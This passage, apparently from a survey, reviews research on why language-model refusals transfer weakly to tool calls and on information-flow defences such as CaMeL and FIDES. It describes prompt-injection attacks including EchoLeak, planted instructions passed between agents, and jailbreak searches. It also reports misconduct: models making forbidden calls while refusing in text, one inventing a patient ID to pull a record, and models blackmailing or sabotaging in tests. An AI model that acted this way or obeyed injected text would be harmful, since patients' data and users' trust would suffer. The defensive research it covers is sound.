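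Some models appear to rely on outside checks. In one GAP run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it should not go along. It then requested four passwords and keys, writing that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The software blocked the calls, but they would have succeeded without enforcement. By a rough keyword classification, Claude recognised a risk and proceeded anyway in 87% of its unsafe runs. Employees also expect a computer system to reject requests they lack permission for, so relying on access controls is not absurd. But it is dangerous when nobody has installed them, and the model had no way to know whether anyone had.

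Fixed rules also have limits. Someone has to write them for each field, and they work best when the tool and its arguments are enough to determine whether a call is allowed. A rule can stop an assistant from opening a medical record, but it's hard to write one that distinguishes a friendly email from a threatening one. A rule that checks each transfer separately, without keeping a running total, would allow both $1,000 transfers in the simulated bank.

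Pan and colleagues use a check called SafeKeep to judge the purpose of a request before any tool runs. The model reads the request with a plain-text description of the tools and decides whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, the system blocks the tools and has the model write a refusal. On AgentHarm, this raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The share of harmful and harmless tasks that the models handled correctly also rose, from 60.9% to 79.6%, so they were not simply refusing everything.

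The gain was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, whose refusals rose from 38.6% to 57.4%. With the same check and the original tool format, that model refused more often (66.4%) but handled fewer tasks correctly overall. SafeKeep also requires the model to make an extra judgement for every request, and on average it still let through nearly three in ten harmful tasks. A hospital might accept that error rate for drafting emails, which a person can read before they are sent, but it would need a fixed rule for changes to patients' records.

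## Why a refusal learned in text carries over only partly to tool calls

Several things could explain why models that refuse in writing still make forbidden tool calls. Safety training may teach a model only what to write and have no effect on its calls, or it may affect calls less strongly than text. The training data may also contain many examples of harmful questions but few of harmful actions. Researchers have tested these explanations by examining models' internal activations and by changing the training data.

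### Safety in the first few words

Much of this research builds on two 2024 findings about chat. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. About 96% of Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and about 97% of Gemma's began with "I am unable".

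When the team made the base models, which have had no safety training, start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary writing, people who open with a refusal rarely go on to do what they were asked, and the base models had already learned this pattern.

To see where safety training had changed the models, the team compared each trained model with its base version one token at a time. At every position, a model gives each possible next token *t* a probability. If the trained model gives it *p(t)* and the base model gives it *q(t)*, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

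*D* = Σ *p(t)* log(*p(t)* / *q(t)*),

which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the trained model opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 5% of the time. If refusing and not refusing are the only options, *D* = 0.96 log(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 log(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7. If the two models give some later word probabilities of 50% and 45%, *D* is only about 0.005.

On harmful answers, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. When an answer already began with the first words of a harmful reply, the trained models' chance of continuing harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

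Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then change their minds. When developers train a model on its own answers, answers that open with a refusal already score well, so the training rarely penalises what would have followed a harmful opening.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that Qwen3 models open a tool call with a special marker instead of words, so the first token shows whether the model will call a tool or reply in text. If safety training mostly made certain opening words more likely, a prompt that makes the marker very likely could bypass much of the training's effect. This link is plausible, but Qi and colleagues did not test tools.

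A model with shallow safety training can still keep track of harm past the first few words of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless content deep into an answer, if researchers read it at the right tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) nevertheless describes current models' safety training as shallow.

### A direction for refusal

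The other finding from 2024 concerns activations. For each token, a model keeps a list of thousands of numbers and updates it in a series of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless).

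Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then the difference *r* is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal is how far a new prompt lies along this arrow, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A prompt at (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, between the harmless average of 1.4 and the harmful average of 6.4.

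A high score along this direction might accompany a refusal without causing it. To test this, Arditi and colleagues changed the activity along the direction in 13 open chat models. Cancelling the activity sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and increasing it produced refusals of harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction helped to cause refusals in these models.

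Later research complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although shifting a model's activations along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

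### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* applies the refusal direction to tool calls. Its benchmark has 2,304 prompts from finance, health care, education and law, half of them harmful. The harmful prompts form 384 triples, each presenting the same request as plain chat, as an ordinary request to a model with tools, and as a request with tools and added pressure, such as a claim to have override access. Twenty fixed software rules flag a call as unsafe if, for example, it asks for protected health data or leaves out a required approval. Only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools triggered the rules.

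The main measure is *conditioned divergence*. If *R* is the set of triples whose chat version the model refused, then

conditioned divergence = (triples in *R* with an unsafe tool call) / (all triples in *R*).

Conditioned divergence is the share of requests refused in chat for which the model makes an unsafe call when it has tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 chat requests and made an unsafe call for about 150 of those, or 52%. A model cannot get a low score just by refusing little in chat, because the measure leaves out requests it did not refuse. Unlike the GAP rate, conditioned divergence compares separate runs of matched requests.

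The table gives percentages. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence, ordinary tool prompt | Conditioned divergence, added pressure | Unsafe calls for requests not refused in chat, ordinary tool prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 66 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 23 | 48 |
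| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Command-R-7B | 67 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Most of the divergence appeared without added pressure. It also did not depend on size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama diverged more than the much smaller Command-R. But Command-R's low divergence partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. It called tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

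All five models made unsafe tool calls less often for requests they refused in chat than for other requests. This may be because some requests are more blatant and easier to decline in any format, but the difference still suggests that something about a request's harmfulness affects the decision to call a tool.

In some runs, the model both refused and made the forbidden call. A user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this and asked for the patient's number. In the same turn, it made up the number "12345" and requested that patient's record, including protected health information.

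### Restoring the refusal signal

The researchers then computed a refusal direction for each model from its chat prompts. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was significantly weaker when the same request came with tools. Llama, the fifth, showed no clear change on average.

A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in every model. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen unsafe run had a 76% to 86% chance of having a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one (an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance). Llama had the highest AUC, so the signal can help identify risky runs even in a model where tools do not lower it on average.

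If the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The team tested this by setting the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. The table shows the percentage of unsafe calls that this prevented and what the model did instead. It also shows how often each model refused harmful chat requests before and after the team cancelled the direction, as a check that the direction controls refusals.

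| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by no call | Replaced by a safe call | Chat refusals, before and after cancelling the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 15 | 9 | 78 → 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 13 | 6 | 49 → 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13 | 9 | 3 | 71 → 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 87 | 3 | 66 → 100 |
| Command-R-7B | 34 | 29 | 6 | 68 → 33 |

Gemma's 90% is based on only about 39 unsafe calls. Llama's figures are also uncertain, because 61% of its runs were unsafe before the signal was restored, compared with 29% in the main test. In the other three models, restoring the signal prevented at most a third of the unsafe calls.

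When the intervention worked, the model usually made no call. For a harmful request that is often the right outcome, though the researchers treat it as a limitation. The hospital assistant should not find a safer way to give Mrs Lind's record to her neighbour. The more serious concern is that the signal also stops legitimate calls, as a separate test suggests. As the team strengthened the signal in Qwen, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, while tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a small increase reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use, but a larger one stopped nearly all calls of both kinds. No setting in any model removed nearly all unsafe calls without seriously damaging useful work.

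The results in the last column of the table limit what these experiments can establish. If the direction controls refusal, cancelling it should make a model refuse less. This happened in Mistral, Llama and Command-R, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Strengthening the direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, but it had almost no effect in Mistral and Gemma. A single direction therefore controlled written refusal in only some of the models. Restoring it may have failed because refusal has little influence on tool calls, or because the direction did not fully capture refusal.

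### Tools, wording and the threshold for refusal

The chat prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* do not mention tools, while the matching tool prompts often ask for a particular tool by name. Tool availability and wording therefore changed together, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the remaining failures to the tools themselves.

Rodríguez and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping each request the same when they made the tools visible. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals. That share was 23% to 62% when they also removed a general instruction to use tools, so the instruction to act matters too.

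Their internal measurements help explain why. Suppose a model refuses when its internal measure of harm, *h*, exceeds a threshold, *θ*. Tools could reduce refusals by lowering *h* or by raising *θ*. If *θ* is 2 in chat and 5 with tools, the model refuses a request with *h* = 4 in chat but makes the tool call when it has tools, even though *h* is the same. It refuses a request with *h* = 6 in both settings.

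The results fit a higher refusal threshold better. A harm direction computed from chat prompts still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts when the models had tools, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same harm reading, the models refused less often with tools. The gap was largest for the third of harmful requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower. In all eight models, the harm reading at which the model refused half of requests was higher with tools.

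Tools also shifted the models' activations, but no more along the harm direction than along randomly chosen directions. The weaker signal in *Behavior Beyond Text* may therefore be partly a side effect of a different prompt, which would help explain why restoring the signal had so little effect.

Refusals with tools were also easier to overturn. The team took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated search for text that would make it comply. With the same search limit, this overturned more tool refusals than chat refusals in all seven models tested. For Llama-3.1-70B, it overturned every tool refusal and none of the chat refusals.

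A refusal may have to overcome a general tendency to call tools, which does not exist in plain chat. This may contribute to the higher threshold. Gong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on harmless requests, with prompts that included a tool description and instructions for formatting a call. The average probability of a call was about 85% when the request was neutral and below 1% when it asked the model to discuss or explore the code. When the prompt included only the formatting instructions, the model almost always called the tool, whatever the request. The experiment did not study safety, so its relevance to harmful calls is still a guess.

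### Training on written refusals alone

A more direct test of transfer is to train a model only on text and see whether its tool calls change. *Before Retrieval Begins* did this in a small pilot. The researchers trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with normal answers, with no tools in the training set. They then tested how often the models fetched a web page for 296 other harmful requests and for harmless requests to summarise the same pages.

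| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before and after (%) | Harmless requests that led to a call, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Before Retrieval Begins* counts the first three models as evidence that written refusals can transfer to calls. Llama-3.2-3B also lost a fifth of its harmless calls. The last three runs failed because Qwen produced repeated call markers and the other two models stopped using the tool. Each model had only one training run, and all the runs used the same settings, so a different run might have gone better or worse.

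Even in the successful runs, training without tools may simply have made the model less likely to call them for any request. This would barely show on harmless requests, where the call rate began at almost 100%. Before training, the odds that Hermes would call the tool for a harmful request were about 5.5 to 1. They fell 13-fold, to about 0.42 to 1. The odds for harmless requests began at about 295 to 1, so the same drop would leave about 23 to 1, or a call rate of 96%. The observed rate was 94.9%. The Hermes result therefore fits a general drop in tool use about as well as it fits a transferred refusal. A better test would use harmless tasks for which the model calls a tool only some of the time.

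Anthropic has stronger evidence that text can affect actions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 had tools and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in about 22% of these tests. Training it on roughly 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

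The team then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant had no tools and took no action, yet the rate fell to about 1%. This took 3 million tokens of text, compared with about 85 million for a similar result with the scenarios. The result also depended on the quality of the advice, since the rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each answer to match the principles Anthropic had set for it.

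These tests measured whether the model did something wrong on its own initiative, not whether it refused a user's harmful request. They still show that training on text alone can change what a model does with tools. They also suggest that short refusals may transfer poorly because a model can learn to produce "I cannot" without learning anything that applies to a database call. An explanation of why an act is wrong is relevant in both settings.

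### Which explanations fit the evidence

Anthropic's results show that refusals learned in text transfer at least partly to actions. This is also supported by findings that models still register harm when they have tools, and that they make unsafe calls less often for requests they refused in chat. The pilot on written refusals adds only weak support, because a general reluctance to use tools could also explain its results.

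The evidence best fits the explanation that refusal transfers from text to tool calls in a weakened form. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues studied could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but a request had to register as more harmful for them to refuse a tool call than to refuse in text. A single refusal direction explains only part of this difference.

The transfer may be weak because the training data lacks tool use. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools. When they added tool descriptions to that training, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. This suggests that the mere presence of tools had made the test scenarios unfamiliar. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training for agents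 made models much safer, and that 84% of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness.

*AgentAlign* (2025) supplies training data for this purpose. It treats safety as a decision *F(x, T)*, where *x* is the instruction, *T* is the set of available tools, and the outcome is to execute or refuse. Chat training covers only cases where *T* is empty. For most open models, however, nobody has shown that this omission causes the gap between refusals in text and refusals of tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell whether the gap arose in the original text training, safety training or tool-use training.

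*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that better training cannot solve the problem, because the harm of an action, unlike that of a text, depends on who has authorised it rather than on its content. A call that transfers $500 looks the same whether the account holder or a thief asked for it. Li and Zhao therefore want software outside the model to give each agent only the permissions it needs. Their argument is convincing when the model has no reliable way to check authority. It is less so for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as ordering a forged passport, because Anthropic's evidence suggests that training can help with these.

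*Before Retrieval Begins* proposes an experiment to help distinguish weak transfer from missing data. Researchers would train copies of the same model on written refusals, on decisions about tool calls, or on both, with the same total amount of training. If examples of tool decisions worked much better than written refusals, missing data would probably be the main cause. If they worked no better, developers would have to look for another cause, perhaps the strong tendency to act that the tool prompt creates.

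## Leaks inside agent systems and the tracking of data flows

A rule at the database can stop the hospital assistant from opening Mrs Lind's record for a neighbour. But if her doctor asks it to book a follow-up appointment, the assistant may need part of the record, and a check on the database call does not control where the contents go next. To control that, developers have to track the data through the whole system.

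### The path of a diagnosis

Suppose the assistant consists of two agents. A coordinator receives the doctor's request, reads Mrs Lind's record and sends a message to an agent that manages the calendar. The message may contain the whole record, including her diagnosis. The calendar agent copies some of this into a tool call, perhaps as a note for the booking service. One of the agents saves a summary in shared memory, and the software logs what both of them wrote, including their reasoning. The coordinator then tells the doctor that the appointment is on Tuesday at ten. This answer doesn't mention the diagnosis, which may still be in the message, the tool call, the shared memory and the log.

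AgentLeak, a February 2026 benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, measures how often this happens. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among health care, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, but the task needs only three. The team gave each scenario to five models, both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, and obtained 4,979 complete runs. Software searched for planted markers and for known formats such as social security numbers, while a judge model looked for paraphrases. Paraphrases such as "being treated for diabetes" made up 82% of the leaks. A human expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

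| Where the data went | Runs with a leak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 4,979 runs |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 4,979 runs |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 4,979 runs |
| Tool arguments | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | Higher than for tool arguments; 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 scenarios per model |

All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may leak at different rates.

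### How many leaks an audit of answers misses

In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final answer was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. The final answer leaked in another 27.2% of runs, so 68.9% leaked by at least one of the three main routes. An audit of final answers would therefore miss about 60% of the runs with a leak (41.7 / 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues also call the 41.7% the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is the share of all runs.

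The share of leaking runs that an audit of answers would miss also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, with private data in 3.3% of its answers and 28.1% of its runs overall, but an audit would miss 88% of its leaking runs. Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% of runs, and an audit would miss only about half of them because its answers also leaked often. An answer without private data was therefore poor evidence that the system's internal messages contained none.

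Attacks had little effect on how often messages leaked. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the difference to attacks, but its own breakdown rules this out, since the larger test's rate was about as high without them. The cause is unclear.

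A more serious uncertainty is what counted as a leak. The paper's formal definition covers only data that the task does not need, but a table of definitions elsewhere in the paper treats all the private data in a scenario as forbidden in internal messages. By that rule, giving the calendar agent Mrs Lind's name would be a leak, even though the agent needs her name to book an appointment. If the team applied the stricter rule, some of the 68.8% consists of messages that the agents had to send.

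### Whether an internal message does harm

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between breaking a data-minimisation rule, raising the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach, in which the data reaches someone who should not have it. AgentLeak measures the first, so its figure of 68.8% of runs does not show that an outsider obtained anything in those runs.

The hospital might object that both agents run on its own machines, and that passing a file to a colleague is not a breach. It could also call the comparison with single agents unfair, because a single agent that reads the whole record has no internal messages to leak through, even though it has read just as much as the two agents. Answers are the only route that both designs share, and the two-agent system leaked through them less often, in 27.2% of runs compared with 43.2% for the single agent.

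But internal copies differ in who can read them and how long they last. A message that the system deletes after the booking adds little risk. A log that an outside contractor can open is more dangerous, and so is a memory entry that may come up in another visitor's conversation. A copy is also riskier if the agent that receives it can send email. Counting messages does not separate these cases, so to know its exposure, a hospital needs a record of who may read each piece of data and where it can go next.

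Filtering the final answer does not reduce internal leaks. In a test without attacks, a filter reduced leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. The team built a prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When the team blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents, only 35% to 65% of tasks succeeded, because the agents needed some of that data.

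A filter also needs a specification of what each answer may contain. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested agents whose memory held facts from separate sessions that together revealed something private. A filter on the answers suppressed these disclosures when it was given an explicit statement of what was allowed, but the agents also refused more of the ordinary tasks.

### Safeguards that leak

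A filter that responds to private data, such as one that stops a model from repeating its training text, can reveal something about that data. Debenedetti and colleagues used such a filter to work out when the training data of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had been collected. In a test on a public language model, they recovered private encryption keys from the training set. This worked even for keys the model had not memorised, because the filter compared the model's output with the original data.

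Removing duplicates from training data can cause a similar problem. Developers do it partly for privacy, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Some also train with differential privacy, which in this case limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record, then for any set *S* of possible trained models,

*P(train(D)* in *S)* ≤ *e*^ε × *P(train(D′)* in *S)*,

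where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose that ten photographs in a dataset each resemble a photograph of Mrs Lind but do not resemble one another. If her photograph is in the dataset, a filter that deletes all near-duplicates removes it and the other ten. If it is absent, the ten remain. Her one record therefore changes ten records in the training data, which weakens the limit from *e*^ε to *e*^(10ε). For ε = 0.5, the factor rises from about 1.6 to 148. The mathematics of the training step is still correct, but it protects only the filtered dataset, whose contents already depend on her photograph. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates first can void the guarantee completely.

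They also found a leak in filters that compare questions from different users to detect an attack. A user can send chosen questions, see which ones the filter rejects, and learn from that what another user has asked. The hospital would run this risk if it kept a shared record of visitors' questions to stop them from piecing together a diagnosis.

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows that filters that detect harmful conversations can reveal whether a particular conversation was in their training data. This can expose people who wrote to a chatbot during a crisis. Screening the training examples by content did not prevent the leak, but adding random noise to the filters' results offered some protection.

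An agent can also leak private information by refusing a request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones and asked it to tidy up. The agent protected the real records by refusing to delete them, and so revealed to the other party which records were real without writing anything sensitive.

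### EchoLeak

In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an email. The attack was an indirect *prompt injection*, in which a model reads text from an outside source and obeys instructions hidden in it. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world prompt injection in a production system that needed no click from the user.

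Copilot could read both the email and the organisation's internal documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the hidden instructions made Copilot retrieve other data and encode it in a request the email's sender could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customer who had been attacked.

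ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, was even harder for a customer to notice. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring the user's browser or company network might never reveal the request.

Reading mail, searching documents and loading web content are all normal for an office assistant. The danger came from letting a stranger's text control what happened to private data. Checking each tool call separately doesn't track where the data or the decision came from. Information flow control adds that record.

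### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In 2025 Debenedetti and a partly different team published CaMeL, a design that uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds logic to CaMeL for checking plans before they run, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a nurse asks the system to email Dr Berg a summary of today's notes on Mrs Lind.

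- A privileged model reads the nurse's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Dr Berg.
- The interpreter runs the program and gives the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. Here, the value is the summary.
- The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The summary gets its labels from the notes.
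- Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the hospital's policy. It can allow the call, block it or ask for confirmation.

If a stranger has hidden an instruction in one of the notes, the quarantined model may write a misleading summary, but the program gains no new steps and still contains only one email, to Dr Berg.

The labels protect the data itself. If a summary draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the summary. For instance, if one document is open to {nurse, Dr Berg, Dr Holm} and the other to {Dr Berg, Dr Holm, pharmacist}, the summary is open to {Dr Berg, Dr Holm}. The interpreter would allow an email to Dr Berg and block one to the pharmacist, regardless of which model suggested them.

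### How FIDES lets an agent plan as it goes

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program before it receives any results, which is awkward when the next step depends on the contents of an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan one step at a time.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It also labels the conversation, and if the model reads untrusted text, the whole conversation becomes untrusted. One policy lets an agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the conversation is trusted. Another lets it send data only to people allowed to read it.

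Such an agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it opened an email, so FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables. The planning model receives only the name, such as "email 1", and can pass it to a tool or have a separate model summarise the contents. It can also open the variable and read the text, but this makes the conversation untrusted.

A compromise is to pass the planning model only a little information from the email. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting mentioned in the email, the separate model can report whether there is one with a "yes" or "no". A stranger who controls the email controls this answer, but one bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on the answer.

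### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. Some of the data in these settings contains hidden instructions. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are averaged over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored.

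| Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both the ordinary agent and FIDES. FIDES finished more of the work under those checks, and its advantage grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1 model.

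The zero results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital would have to guess which fields a stranger might control, and an attack could come through any field it wrongly trusted.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks and found a much larger drop in task performance. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded.

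Garby and colleagues also examined why attacks fail. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. Separating the plan from the data is generally enough to defeat these attacks, so only the other 47 pairings really test the labels. With its checks on, their own agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot establish whether a bill is genuine when the user has told the agent to follow the bill's payment details.

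*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of information flow control. The comparisons show a loss of up to 30% of tasks, but their unprotected agents act without asking anyone for approval. Real products often require it. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, asks the user before any call that does more than read. An agent that uses information flow labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy.

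The Prudentia system gives the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It also lets the user approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

People may also read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. But approving the email makes everything in it trusted, including any line the user overlooked. The two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited this kind of approval, which the agent's own plan had given to the file. A hospital might reasonably allow such approval for a colleague's to-do list and forbid it for messages from the public.

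FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, addresses a different problem, in which the attacker is the person asking for data and uses no hidden instructions. It labels each record with its owner, and software outside the conversation checks every attempt to write or share. Across their tests, it leaked at most 3.3% of the private items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. When they tried the tidying-up request on an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, an earlier defence leaked 34.7% of the items and FlowSeal leaked none. FlowSeal still relies partly on a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, but the attacker cannot talk to that model through the conversation.

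### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail in the messages between agents, where AgentLeak found the most leaks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague called Julie on Slack. They also planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider.

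The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole message as trusted and added the email to its plan. Every agent obeyed its own rules, but the untrusted label was lost when the text moved from one agent's data to another agent's instructions.

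Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The first contains instructions and may not depend on any tool's output. The second carries data and its labels in variables that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads.

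They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 runs, so the weakness exists but rarely affected the outcome in this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model have beaten every leading model in larger trials.

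On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models therefore seem to handle planning in advance better. The figures don't include any further reduction from checking who may read what, because the team switched those policies off.

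### What can still get out

Even a plan that passes every check can leak information through its choices. Suppose a program loads one web page if Mrs Lind has a certain illness and another if she does not. Neither request contains her diagnosis, but the owner of the pages can infer it from which one the program loads. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers discuss this case and two others: an error that changes the program's visible next step, and a program that uses a clock to time an operation. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels whatever depends on a choice based on secret data, which handles their examples of the first two cases. The interpreter has no clock, to address the third.

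Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter still missed some of these flows. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" only if the patient is healthy. CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only when the program changes the variable. If the patient is ill, the program skips the change, so the variable keeps the value "yes" and its public label, although anyone who sees it can infer the illness.

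They also found a leak in the code around the interpreter, which retries when a policy blocks a plan. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but unlimited retries could reveal a 512-bit key in 512 attempts. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, but it inherits the problem with skipped changes.

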